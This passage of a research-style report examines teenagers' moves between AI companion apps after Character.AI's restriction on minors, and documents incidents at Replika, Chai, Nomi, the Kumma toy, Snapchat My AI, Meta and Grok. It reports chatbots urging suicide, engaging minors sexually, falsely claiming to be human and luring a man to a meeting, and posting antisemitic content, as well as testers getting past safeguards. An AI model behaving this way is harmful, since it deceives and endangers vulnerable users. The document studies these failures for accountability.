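| ChatGPT | 279 (28%) | 27 (44%) |
| Snapchat My AI | 62 (6%) | 2 (3%) |
| Janitor AI | 26 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
| PolyBuzz | 20 (2%) | 7 (11%) |
| Chai | 9 (1%) | 0 |
| Talkie | 1 (0.1%) | 0 |

Teenagers mentioned the four smaller companion apps 56 times in total, a fifth as often as ChatGPT, although the selection rule favoured the companion apps. Any post that mentioned one of them was included, whereas a post about ChatGPT had to describe someone using it for company, support or role-play. If displaced people mostly go to places they already know, as research on crime suggests, ChatGPT was the obvious place to go.

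Where minors went probably depends on what they wanted from a chatbot. About 31 per cent of the teenagers' posts discussed emotional support or advice, which ChatGPT gives readily. Another 25 per cent discussed romantic or sexual use, and teenagers who want that may find Janitor AI or PolyBuzz more accommodating. So the smaller apps may have received fewer of the displaced teenagers than ChatGPT did, but more of the risky conversations.

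The teenagers mentioned bots inside social networks less often in their posts. Apart from Snapchat's My AI, they named Grok five times and Meta AI once. Meta also restricted teenagers' access to its own characters, which would have made it a less useful alternative. Data on how much time teenagers spent with My AI after leaving Character.AI would show whether they moved to it, but only Snap, the company behind Snapchat, could match those records to ages.

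The table can't show movement because Berkane and colleagues pooled three and a half years of posts. They are releasing the post IDs, so another researcher could split the posts at 25 November 2025 and compare how often each product appears before and after. Only 20 posts name PolyBuzz, so this comparison would reveal only a large shift.

Parents are a poor source on where their children went. They mentioned companion apps about half as often as teenagers did, and when they mentioned PolyBuzz, it was usually because they had found messages on a child's phone. Parents who read a chat log notice explicit messages, but a conversation about a quarrel with a friend looks harmless to them. A count based on parents' complaints would therefore overstate moves to sexual apps and miss teenagers who now confide in ChatGPT every night.

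Moving a character is technically simple, since it is mostly a written description. In the Discord study, 59 per cent of self-declared minors had created at least one character, so many already knew how to do it. The relationship is harder to move, and one user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues thought a character recreated on another service would not feel like the same companion. In earlier research cited by Do and colleagues, Jaime Banks studied 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, and found that many still tried to rebuild their companion elsewhere.

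Much of the alleged harm on Character.AI developed over weeks of conversation, so starting over on another app matters for safety. A teenager who moves loses some of that history, and the new character may never become as important to them. But a teenager who pastes in the old conversations may resume where they left off, on an app with weaker safeguards.

### Guided stories, or no chatbot

Blake and colleagues also closely read 148 posts by minors and identified three reasons for using characters: to seek comfort or relief, to invent and explore stories, and to work out who they were. The same teenager could do all three on different days.

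A guided story can replace some role-play. A teenager who liked directing a troupe of travelling actors still gets characters and a plot, though with less control. The format offers little to someone who wanted to describe a bad day and get a reply. It therefore probably keeps the users who were least at risk, but only Character.AI's usage figures could confirm this.

Some of these users had creative outlets besides chatbots. Several wrote stories on Wattpad, a website for amateur fiction. They used Character.AI to develop ideas but could keep writing without it.

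Evidence from before the ban suggests that restrictions can lead people to quit altogether. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 posts that people who gave their age as 13 to 17 wrote on the Character.AI forum from January 2023 to April 2025. The teenagers described leaving when they recognised that the app was harming them, when life offline improved, or when changes to the app frustrated them.

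The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", so their sample leans towards people who struggled with the app, including some who relapsed. People who lost interest and forgot about Character.AI had no reason to write on its forum, so the posts probably understate how many people stopped easily. To show that they stopped, researchers would need to ask former users some months later which chatbots they use.

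### How people reacted to losing a companion

Losing access was painful for some minors. One user quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues said an app had helped them manage their mental health and was now closed to them because they were a minor. Others accepted limits on sexual material but objected to losing comfort and creative play. These accounts come from 17,053 quotations in 3,930 posts that a language model classified as likely to be by teenagers. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95 per cent of the posts the model labelled as teenagers' matched the reference labels, but it missed 26 per cent of the teenagers' posts.

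To measure reactions on a larger scale, Do and colleagues listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or withdrew a companion, including Character.AI's restriction on minors. For the 19 with enough data, they modeled 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it.

Classifiers labelled each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thinking. The researchers estimated the trend before each change and measured the jump from it when the change came. To allow for events that affected everyone, they also tracked Reddit forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

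On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 per cent, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts by 11.5 per cent. If 2 per cent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2 per cent would have done so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 1 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent. Stress rose by 6 per cent and then declined by about 0.4 per cent a day relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel the rise in roughly two weeks.

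The jump in suicidal expression was larger, by 46 per cent in the odds, when a change removed something the relationship depended on. Ending open-ended chat is such a change. But the average covers a wide range of events, most of which affected adults, so it doesn't measure how the ban affected teenagers.

Reddit is also an imperfect measure of distress. People who post on a companion app's forum are more attached to the app than most users are. The share of distressed posts can rise because contented users stop posting, even if nobody feels worse. The classifiers rely on words and short phrases, so they may misclassify a post mourning a "dead" character as suicidal. Do and colleagues acknowledge that they measure what communities express, not individuals' mental health. They also assign each event a single start date, although Character.AI phased in its restriction over about four weeks.

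### The missing terms in the displacement quotient

The displacement quotient compares harm in the restricted place (A) with harm in the place users would likely move to (B), both relative to an unaffected comparison (C). For the ban, A would be serious harm to minors on Character.AI. Its level is unknown both before and after the ban, and lawsuits are too few and arrive too late to provide either figure.

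Harm on other companion apps is also a poor guide to whether minors moved there, because several of the apps they may have moved to were changing too. According to Do and colleagues, Talkie disappeared from Apple's app store during the period they studied, Chai experimented with showing only the last 14 days of conversation, and Janitor AI lost access to a model supplied by another company. Harm on one of these apps could therefore have fallen even as teenagers arrived from Character.AI.

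Character.AI's ban created a promising comparison between people who had just turned 18, who kept open-ended chat, and people a few months younger, who lost it. The two groups are otherwise very similar, so the difference in how their use of other apps changed would be a fair estimate of how much use moved to those apps. This requires measuring only time spent, which is more common than harm and easier to count.

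Suppose that 17-year-old users spent 60 minutes a day on Character.AI before the ban and 10 afterwards, and that their time on other chatbots rose from 40 minutes to 65. That 25-minute rise equals half of the time lost on Character.AI, but some of it would have happened anyway if 18-year-olds' time on other chatbots rose from 40 minutes to 50 over the same months. With the 18-year-olds as C, the quotient is (65/50 − 40/40) / (10/50 − 60/40) = 0.3 / −1.3, or about −0.23. On these invented figures, less than a quarter of the reduction moved to other chatbots.

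The result of this comparison might not hold for younger children, because a 17-year-old can pass as an adult more easily than a 13-year-old. The comparison also weights every hour equally, although an hour on a laxer app may be riskier than the hour it replaced.

### China restricts the whole market

When one company excludes minors, its competitors remain open to them, but China's 2026 rules apply to every provider in the country. Five state agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* on 10 April, effective 15 July. The measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors and forbid providers to induce emotional dependence in anyone. Providers must also follow rules on copying data, giving notice before a service ends, handling appeals and intervening when a user is at risk.

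Several large providers restricted or withdrew user-created characters, while others adjusted their services and kept them running. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how users responded on RedNote, a Chinese social network, using 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies from the four months after the announcement. The paper does not claim that the rules caused any particular company's decision.

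Some users kept their original companion where they could, while others moved it to another service, rebuilt it on their own equipment, or stopped investing in such relationships. Those who changed provider were still subject to the same national rules and could lose the companion again. Rebuilding at home gave people more control but required hardware and skills that many didn't have. Even users who had saved every conversation sometimes found that the new version lacked the old one's memories or manner.

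This evidence suggests that a market-wide rule makes it harder for users to move but doesn't stop them. Yuan and colleagues chose their material to understand people's experiences, not to measure how common they were, so the size of the effect is unknown. RedNote's users are also mostly young adults, so the study is better evidence of how attached users behave than of what happened to Chinese minors. If a provider withdrew custom characters from everyone, adults also lost their companions as a side effect of the transition.

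### The dispute over remedies

Supporters of bans and age assurance argue that companies have not shown that companion apps can be safe for children. Accounts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues give this some support. One user reported that a chatbot continued a sexual role-play after the user revealed they were underage. A company can't reliably offer teenagers a milder version if it doesn't know its users' ages or if its characters ignore those ages.

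In a March 2025 poll on Character.AI's Discord server, 57 per cent of about 4,000 respondents chose 17 as the youngest age at which someone should use the app unsupervised, according to Blake and colleagues. Some older users may have wanted a high age limit for selfish reasons, since they blamed the presence of minors for stricter filters.

Opponents, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warn that bans push minors to worse products and take away support. The evidence for the loss of support is stronger. Berkane and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the teenagers' posts they studied mentioned emotional support as a benefit, while 19 per cent mentioned attachment or dependence as a risk. The researchers caution against using their findings to argue for outright restriction, because some adolescents have few other sources of support. They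 also point out that age gates and content filters do nothing about emotional reliance among the users who remain.

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret distress after a companion disappears. Opponents of a ban see it as evidence that the companion was helping, while supporters see it as dependence and a reason to end the relationship before it becomes stronger. Both can be true of the same teenager. A study that stops after 14 days can't separate them, because someone recovering from dependence and someone who has lost real support may both feel awful in the first fortnight. Researchers need to know how they are six months later.

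Companies could make losing access to a chatbot less harsh by offering practical help, such as exported conversations, a farewell or mental health resources. Do and colleagues found that loneliness jumped more, by 49 per cent in the odds, when a company offered no such help. Poor advance communication was not linked to a larger immediate jump on any measure, which suggests that Character.AI's four weeks' notice was not enough by itself. But only 8 of the 30 events they studied included practical help, and the companies that provided it may have been more considerate in other ways.

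A New York law signed on 28 October 2026 uses restriction and age assurance, and it covers general assistants as well as companion apps. This addresses the most obvious weakness of a ban on companion apps alone, since a teenager who loses access to a character may already have ChatGPT on the same phone. But people who only want help with a spreadsheet also face age checks, and teenagers may lose the assistant they turn to when no adult is available.

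The law will have much less effect on a model that runs on someone's own computer. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues had already used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for a companion platform, because they found waiting for access to return unbearable. Few teenagers will do this, but those who do are likely to be among the most attached. If they start writing about suicide, no company will see it.

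## Smaller developers: Chai, Replika, Nomi and the Kumma teddy bear

Character.AI attracted the lawsuits, but other companion apps had already been involved in serious incidents. In December 2021, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle after a Replika persona had encouraged him. In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported the suicide of a father of two who had spent weeks talking to a persona on an app called Chai.

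Companion apps had serious cases from the start, though most of the attention was on other products. The dates of these cases don't fit the idea that serious harm began with the flagship chatbots and moved to companion apps in 2024.

### Replika

Luka, a company in San Francisco, launched Replika in 2017. Each user names a single persona and chooses its role, such as friend or romantic partner. Luka has run the app on both scripted lines and language models, which for a time included OpenAI's GPT-3.

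On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. Ciriello (2025) writes in *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* that Chail had planned the attack with a Replika chatbot, but the messages prosecutors read out in court suggest that the chatbot played a smaller role. Chail told his Replika persona, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. His motive, revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, didn't come from the app. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. Luka, Replika's developer, was not on trial, so the court did not have to decide how responsible the company was.

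The official response to Replika came in February 2023, when the Italian data protection authority ordered its developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited risks to children and the lack of an age check, and its order was unrelated to Windsor. Some adults complained that the persona kept sending sexual messages after they had said they weren't interested.

Luka removed erotic role-play the same month. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) recounts that users filled Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal, and that the forum's moderators put up suicide-prevention resources. The chief executive later conceded that the update had made users lose their "unique relationship". Within weeks, the company began restoring erotic role-play, at least for some users. A small company that depends on subscriptions will struggle to keep a restriction that its most devoted customers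 hate.

The outcry is a poor guide to how companion users normally feel. Fabes used language models to code 5,504 Reddit posts from eight companion communities. Only 45 per cent concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search favoured words such as "soulmate" and "attached". Of those posts, 33 per cent were positive in tone, 18 per cent were negative and 16 per cent were mixed. The rest expressed no emotion.

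In April 2025, more than two years after its order, the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million, mainly for processing data without a valid legal basis and failing to check users' ages. This is the heaviest official penalty in any of the four cases. The fine was for breaches of data protection law and doesn't establish that the app's conversations injured anyone.

### Chai

Chai offered a choice of personas, including a "possessive girlfriend" and a "rockstar boyfriend", and let users create their own. Its founders claimed five million users in 2023. The company, Chai Research, ran the app on its own tuned version of GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Part of the tuning used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people rate highly or respond to well.

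The Belgian newspaper La Libre called the man who died Pierre, to protect his family. He was in his thirties and had become very anxious about the climate. The first signs had appeared about two years earlier, according to The Brussels Times. For six weeks he confided in a persona named Eliza. According to chat logs that his widow gave La Libre, the persona told him that his wife and children were dead, claimed to be jealous of his wife, and promised that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. He asked whether Eliza would save the planet if he killed himself.

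His widow is convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot. She knew him and had read the logs, so her view deserves weight, but his anxiety began long before those six weeks. As in Sewell Setzer's case, the logs can't show whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

In Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), Chai co-founder Thomas Rianlan said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His colleague William Beauchamp said the team had worked around the clock to add a notice that appears when someone discusses something unsafe. But when Vice's reporters tested the app by explicitly asking for help with suicide, it still gave them methods.

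Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke with the family and called the death "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. EleutherAI could not withdraw GPT-J because the model was open-weight, so only Chai or a government could have stopped the service.

The Brussels Times put ChatGPT in its headline, although the article correctly named GPT-J. Anyone counting incidents by headline would have attributed this incident to a flagship chatbot.

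Pierre, Chail and the people who later tested Nomi were all adults. This fits the expectation, drawn from Character.AI, that a similar design with an adult audience would also cause harm but lead to fewer lawsuits. However, one death and one break-in are weak evidence, and both drew public attention because they were so extreme.

### Nomi

Glimpse AI markets its app, Nomi, as a companion "with memory and a soul" and promises unfiltered chats. Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster from Minnesota, had been talking to a Nomi girlfriend called Erin for five months. In late January 2025, it told him to kill himself and suggested ways of doing so. He was never at risk. He pushes chatbots into absurd situations for his show, and had told Erin that it was dead and speaking from the afterlife.

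That plot could have caused the result, so Nowatzki tested a second persona on the default settings. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) reports that when he talked to it about despair, it recommended methods of suicide within six prompts. He had also switched on a feature that lets the persona write first, and the next day he found two unprompted messages urging him to go through with it. Those messages are harder to attribute to clever prompting, because he hadn't written anything in between.

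Nowatzki asked the company for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a crisis-line number. A support worker replied that the company didn't want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". A representative told Guo that simple word blocks have severe consequences of their own, and that the company was teaching the model to listen and care.

The objection to word blocks has some merit, since a companion that goes silent when a user mentions suicide could leave a lonely person worse off. But the objection doesn't apply to showing a crisis line's phone number, which wouldn't interrupt the conversation.

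Ciriello, a lecturer in information systems at the University of Sydney, tested Nomi separately after an anonymous tip. He got past the age check with a false birth date and a throwaway email address. In under 90 minutes on the free version, the app played a child in sexual role-play, encouraged him to kill himself when he pretended to feel guilty, and supported the idea of killing others as well.

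Glimpse AI called this a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt", meaning a deliberate effort to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, and said every major model is vulnerable to one. It also complained that it had not received the evidence. The Conversation, which published the article, had sent a detailed summary but no transcript. Ciriello did set up an extreme scenario, so his test shows what the app permitted rather than what a typical user sees. Nowatzki's second test is better evidence of typical use, although it was a single conversation and he was looking for harmful responses. Neither investigation identifies the language model behind the app.

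The company insisted that Nomi was for adults only, but Google's app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. When Ciriello wrote in April 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had not acted against any AI companion. In October it sent legal notices to Glimpse AI, Chai Research, Character Technologies and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children. Australian industry codes requiring companion services to keep harmful material from minors took effect in March 2026.

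By then another Australian, Samuel McCarthy, had recorded Nomi telling him to stab his father. The AI Incident Database's *Emotionally vulnerable individuals* entry lists McCarthy as a person harmed, but he too was testing the app, posing as a 15-year-old. The public record on Nomi consists largely of tests and users' own complaints, and it shows a dangerous product but no confirmed injury.

### The Kumma teddy bear

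Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker inside, made by FoloToy of Singapore. It records what a child says, sends it over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose other models through a web page.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for the consumer group PIRG and tested three, because the fourth could not stay connected to the internet. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex and other sensitive subjects. Kumma had the weakest safeguards. It told the researchers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it explained sexual fetishes at length. When they brought up "kink", it went into detail and asked about the user's own preferences, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. The testers were adults,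 and some of these conversations lasted up to an hour.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies, a step EleutherAI could not have taken against Chai. FoloToy first said it would withdraw the bear, then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*.

Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributes the bear's sexual material to GPT-4o and its advice on knives, pills and matches to a model from the French company Mistral, which was also available for the toy. OpenAI's suspension could therefore have stopped only the sexual material. A toymaker that loses one supplier can also connect the same bear to another. This is displacement too, though parents would have no reason to notice it.

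Kumma was back on sale after about a week. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the available models, while eNCA reported that FoloToy's website listed Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. Both accounts could be correct, because developers can use Coze to build chatbots on other companies' models. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered Landymore's question about whether the suspension had ended. When PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer gave its earlier answers about matches and kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy had evidently dealt with the examples in the report, but that doesn't show the bear was safe, especially since Murray and colleagues found that toys answered the same question differently on different occasions.

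It isn't obvious whose failure this was. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it let toymakers use its models in products for that age group, under a policy that required the toymakers to keep minors safe. It offers customers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers had to use them. The results for other toys suggest that FoloToy was at fault. A talking rocket from Curio and a robot from Miko also appeared to use OpenAI's technology in part, and they turned away most of the dangerous questions. The comparison is rough because neither maker disclosed exactly which model it used, but it suggests that the safeguards a small company adds or omits can matter as much as the model it uses.

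Kumma counts as a non-flagship product, but if harms are counted by model instead, half of its bad answers are attributed to the company that makes the best-known flagship chatbot.

### Who has to answer questions

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children from chatbots that act as companions. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (FTC, 2025; Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Because Meta owns Instagram, the seven companies belong to six corporate groups. Character Technologies was the only recipient whose main business was companion chatbots. The FTC did not send orders to Chai Research, Luka, Glimpse AI or FoloToy.

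The Commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits. It used a power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, so whether a company was on the list did not indicate whether it had done anything wrong.

There is a good case for the choice, because an agency with limited staff that wants to protect as many children as possible should start with the products most of them use. Guo cites figures of 51 million downloads for Character.AI and 120,000 for Nomi.

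But a compulsory order yields the most new information from companies that publish little. OpenAI releases each major model with a document describing its tests and known weaknesses, and it employs safety staff. Nomi is self-funded, and a volunteer moderator removed the screenshots that Nowatzki posted on its Discord server. Glimpse AI's chief executive did not answer Guo's detailed questions, including whether the app had any safeguards. Murray and colleagues had to read the fine print of Curio's privacy policy to find out which AI companies might receive a child's data from its toy. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, quoted PIRG's R.J. Cross as saying there was "practically no idea" how companies test AI toys before release.

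On 16 December 2025, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to six toymakers, including FoloToy and Mattel, according to Fairplay (2026). Mattel had announced a partnership with OpenAI but no products, and said the first would not be for children under 13, according to Michigan Public's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). The senators' letter had no legal force of its own, and neither did an open letter that Fairplay organised in January 2026, in which about 100 experts and organisations asked toy companies to be more transparent.

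### Less harm or less looking?

Press coverage is an unreliable measure of how serious an incident was. The AI Incident Database holds seven reports on the Chai death and nine on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, so the developer's size made little difference there. It holds 22 on a man in Southampton who lost £200 in gift cards to a scam that used celebrity deepfakes. Its entry *Nomi Chatbots Reportedly Encouraged Suicide, Sexual Violence, Terrorism, and Hate Speech* lists five reports, but these draw on only two investigations, and at least one of the reports is a reprint.

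A clean record is weak evidence that a small app is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that Character.AI causes one serious incident a year for every million downloads and Nomi causes ten. Character.AI would then cause 51 incidents a year and Nomi an average of 1.2. If incidents occur independently, the chance that Nomi has none in a given year is e^−1.2, or about 30 per cent. If the press reports only one incident in five, the chance that it reports no Nomi case that year is e^−0.24, or about 79 per cent, even though Nomi is ten times as dangerous per download.

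Small apps could also do a lot of harm together. Ciriello counts more than 100 companion services. A hundred apps of Nomi's size and assumed danger would cause 120 incidents a year, more than twice as many as Character.AI. Each app would average only about one, so there would be no single company for a journalist to investigate or a lawyer to sue.

The way these cases came to light suggests that much of the lack of reports about smaller developers is due to few people looking for problems. A widow went to a newspaper, a podcaster kept screenshots, someone sent an academic a tip, and a consumer group happened to publish a toy report every autumn. None of the companies disclosed its own problem first. On Nomi's Discord server, users had been describing bots that talked about suicide since 2023. One wrote that November that a persona had proposed a suicide pact, then backed down when pressed.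 The complaints reached the press 14 months later, through the podcaster.

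## Chatbots inside social networks: My AI, Meta AI and Grok

Large, well-known developers have also released badly guarded chatbots. Snap, Meta and xAI each offered one to existing users of a social network. Snap added My AI to its messaging app, Snapchat, in 2023. Meta offers an assistant, Meta AI, and a range of characters on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which answers posts on X.

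### What a social network changes

Social networks add chatbots to their existing apps through updates, whereas someone who wants a Replika persona has to find the app, install it and choose a role. Snap placed My AI at the top of the chat list, above the user's friends, and at first only paying subscribers could remove it. Many of those who received it were teenagers, and parents who would have refused a companion app may have allowed Snapchat years earlier.

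The chatbot's messages appear in the same list and style as messages from real people. A company can also give the chatbot a first name, a cartoon face or a celebrity's voice. Most users can still easily tell that it isn't a person, but a child or a confused adult loses some of the usual signs that they are talking to software.

On X, the replies are often public as well. Anyone can tag Grok under a post, and everyone who reads the thread sees the answer, so an abusive reply can hurt people who have never used a chatbot. Strangers can also steer Grok, because their posts become part of the text it responds to. But thousands of people may notice a public mistake within minutes, whereas a private chat on Messenger usually has one human reader.

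### Snapchat's My AI

Snap first gave My AI to paying subscribers, thousands of them teenagers, and released it to everyone on 19 April 2023. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) describes early tests that The Washington Post reported and the state later cited in its complaint. My AI told a tester posing as a 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. When a tester posing as a 12-year-old girl said she was going to meet a 31-year-old man, it gave her tips for making her first sexual encounter "romantic". In other tests, it claimed to be a real 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a tester posing as a 13-year-old.

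Testers looking for failures held these conversations, and no child took part. But in the first two, the testers only had to give an age and ask a question that a teenager might ask. The romantic tips would have been harmless for two adults, but the chatbot gave them to a user who had said she was 12.

On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department, which could take the case to court. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) says the investigation began with a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. The statement mentions risks and harms to young users but gives no examples, and the complaint is not public. Snap said My AI had "rigorous safety and privacy processes" and that the Commission "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US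 FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

According to the FTC's record, three members voted to publish the statement and two were absent. One of the absent members, Ferguson (2025), wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* that the complaint misread the law and conflicted with the First Amendment. Four days later President Trump made him chairman. In May 2026 the FTC's page on the case still listed only the two statements from January 2025, so the referral had produced neither a public lawsuit nor a finding in Snap's favour.

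Utah sued Snap in June 2025 over My AI, drug sales and sextortion, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025). Texas sued in February 2026, alleging that My AI is one of several features that keep children on the app, as FOX 4's *Texas sues Snapchat alleging addictive design and child safety violations* (2026) reports.

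West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the state claims that My AI can access a child's location even when the child has hidden it from friends, an allegation that would not arise with a separate companion app. The state also claims that Snap sends children's conversations with the chatbot to OpenAI, although Snap's privacy policy told users that it doesn't share private communications with service providers. No court has ruled on these claims. The attorney general highlighted two children's deaths when he announced the suit, but both followed contact with human predators on Snapchat, not conversations with My AI. A database that classified the whole lawsuit as a chatbot case would wrongly count these deaths as chatbot harms.

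### Meta's written rules

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI and the company's other chatbots. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. In one example, the chatbot could call every part of an eight-year-old child a masterpiece.

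Meta's rules allowed the romantic messages, so even a filter that enforced those rules perfectly would have let them through. The failure at Character.AI was different, because message filters there could miss a harm that developed over weeks.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids*. The rules set a minimum standard and did not describe the replies Meta preferred. Still, the passages are hard to see as an oversight, because Horwitz reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them.

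Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, made public in January 2026, suggest that the company had argued about romantic chatbots and minors for some time. In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that romantic personas of minors for adult users were "not advisable or defensible", according to Storyboard18. Two months later, employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use, according to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*.

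Meta's spokesman answered that the same documents show Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be unavailable to younger users and that adults not create underage romantic chatbots. Both accounts could be true, because a rule against explicit chat does not prohibit romantic chat. Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so they are evidence of what his employees thought he wanted.

### "Big sis Billie"

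In 2023 Meta promoted a character called Billie, which it had created with Kendall Jenner. It later dropped its celebrity-styled characters but left a variant, "Big sis Billie", running on Messenger, according to MWN Lifestyle.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man from Piscataway, New Jersey, exchanged romantic messages with this persona in early 2025. According to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), the persona repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to its apartment. It gave him an address in New York City and an entry code, and asked whether to expect a kiss. On 25 March he left home at night to catch a train, although his family begged him to stay. He fell in a car park near Rutgers University, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

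Meta declined to discuss the death. Its only comment on the persona, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, was that Big sis Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". This comment doesn't address the complaint that the chatbot had claimed to be a real person.

The fall was an accident, and the AI Incident Database's *Big sis Billie* entry describes the conversation only as "linked" to it. Still, the connection to the chatbot is clearer than in the suicide cases, because the chatbot had invited Wongbandue to meet a woman who existed only in the chat, and he was on his way to meet her when he fell. A rule that no persona may claim to be human or propose a meeting would have addressed this danger. Meta's later limits on teenagers would not have protected him, because he was an adult.

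### Meta's limits on teenagers, and the courts

Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with minors, and to avoid romance with them. Teenagers would be able to use only characters meant for education or developing skills. According to Income Magazine's *Meta limitează chatboturile AI pentru adolescenţi*, the measures were temporary and Meta planned to phase them in across English-speaking countries. Common Sense Media concluded that no one under 18 should use Meta AI and that it needed to be rebuilt from scratch.

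In October Meta previewed a control that would let parents switch off private chats with its AI characters. On 23 January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). LatestLY reports that Meta wanted to build parental controls into the new version rather than add them to the old one. The announcement came days before the New Mexico trial. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about chatbots out of that trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026).

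Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant, which the company said already had suitable protections. A teenager who lost access to a character could therefore switch to another chatbot in the same app, and the switch would not show up in download figures.

Bloomberg's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reports that New Mexico won its jury trial against Meta on consumer protection law. The verdict was about the platform, so it doesn't settle whether the chatbots harmed anyone. In August 2026 Meta, which denied the allegations, agreed to pay a group of states up to $17 billion over ten years. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists changes that include a default two-hour daily limit for minors and a block on night-time use, but none specifically about chatbots. These limits may still reduce minors' late-night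 conversations with chatbots.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X, four days after Musk announced that it had improved "significantly". It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of Congress sent to Musk. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

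On 9 July Musk explained that month's posts by writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the responsibility on the people who had provoked it. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed an update that had brought old code back into use for 16 hours, from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July until roughly 3 p.m. the next day. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the code included instructions for Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and language of a post in its reply.

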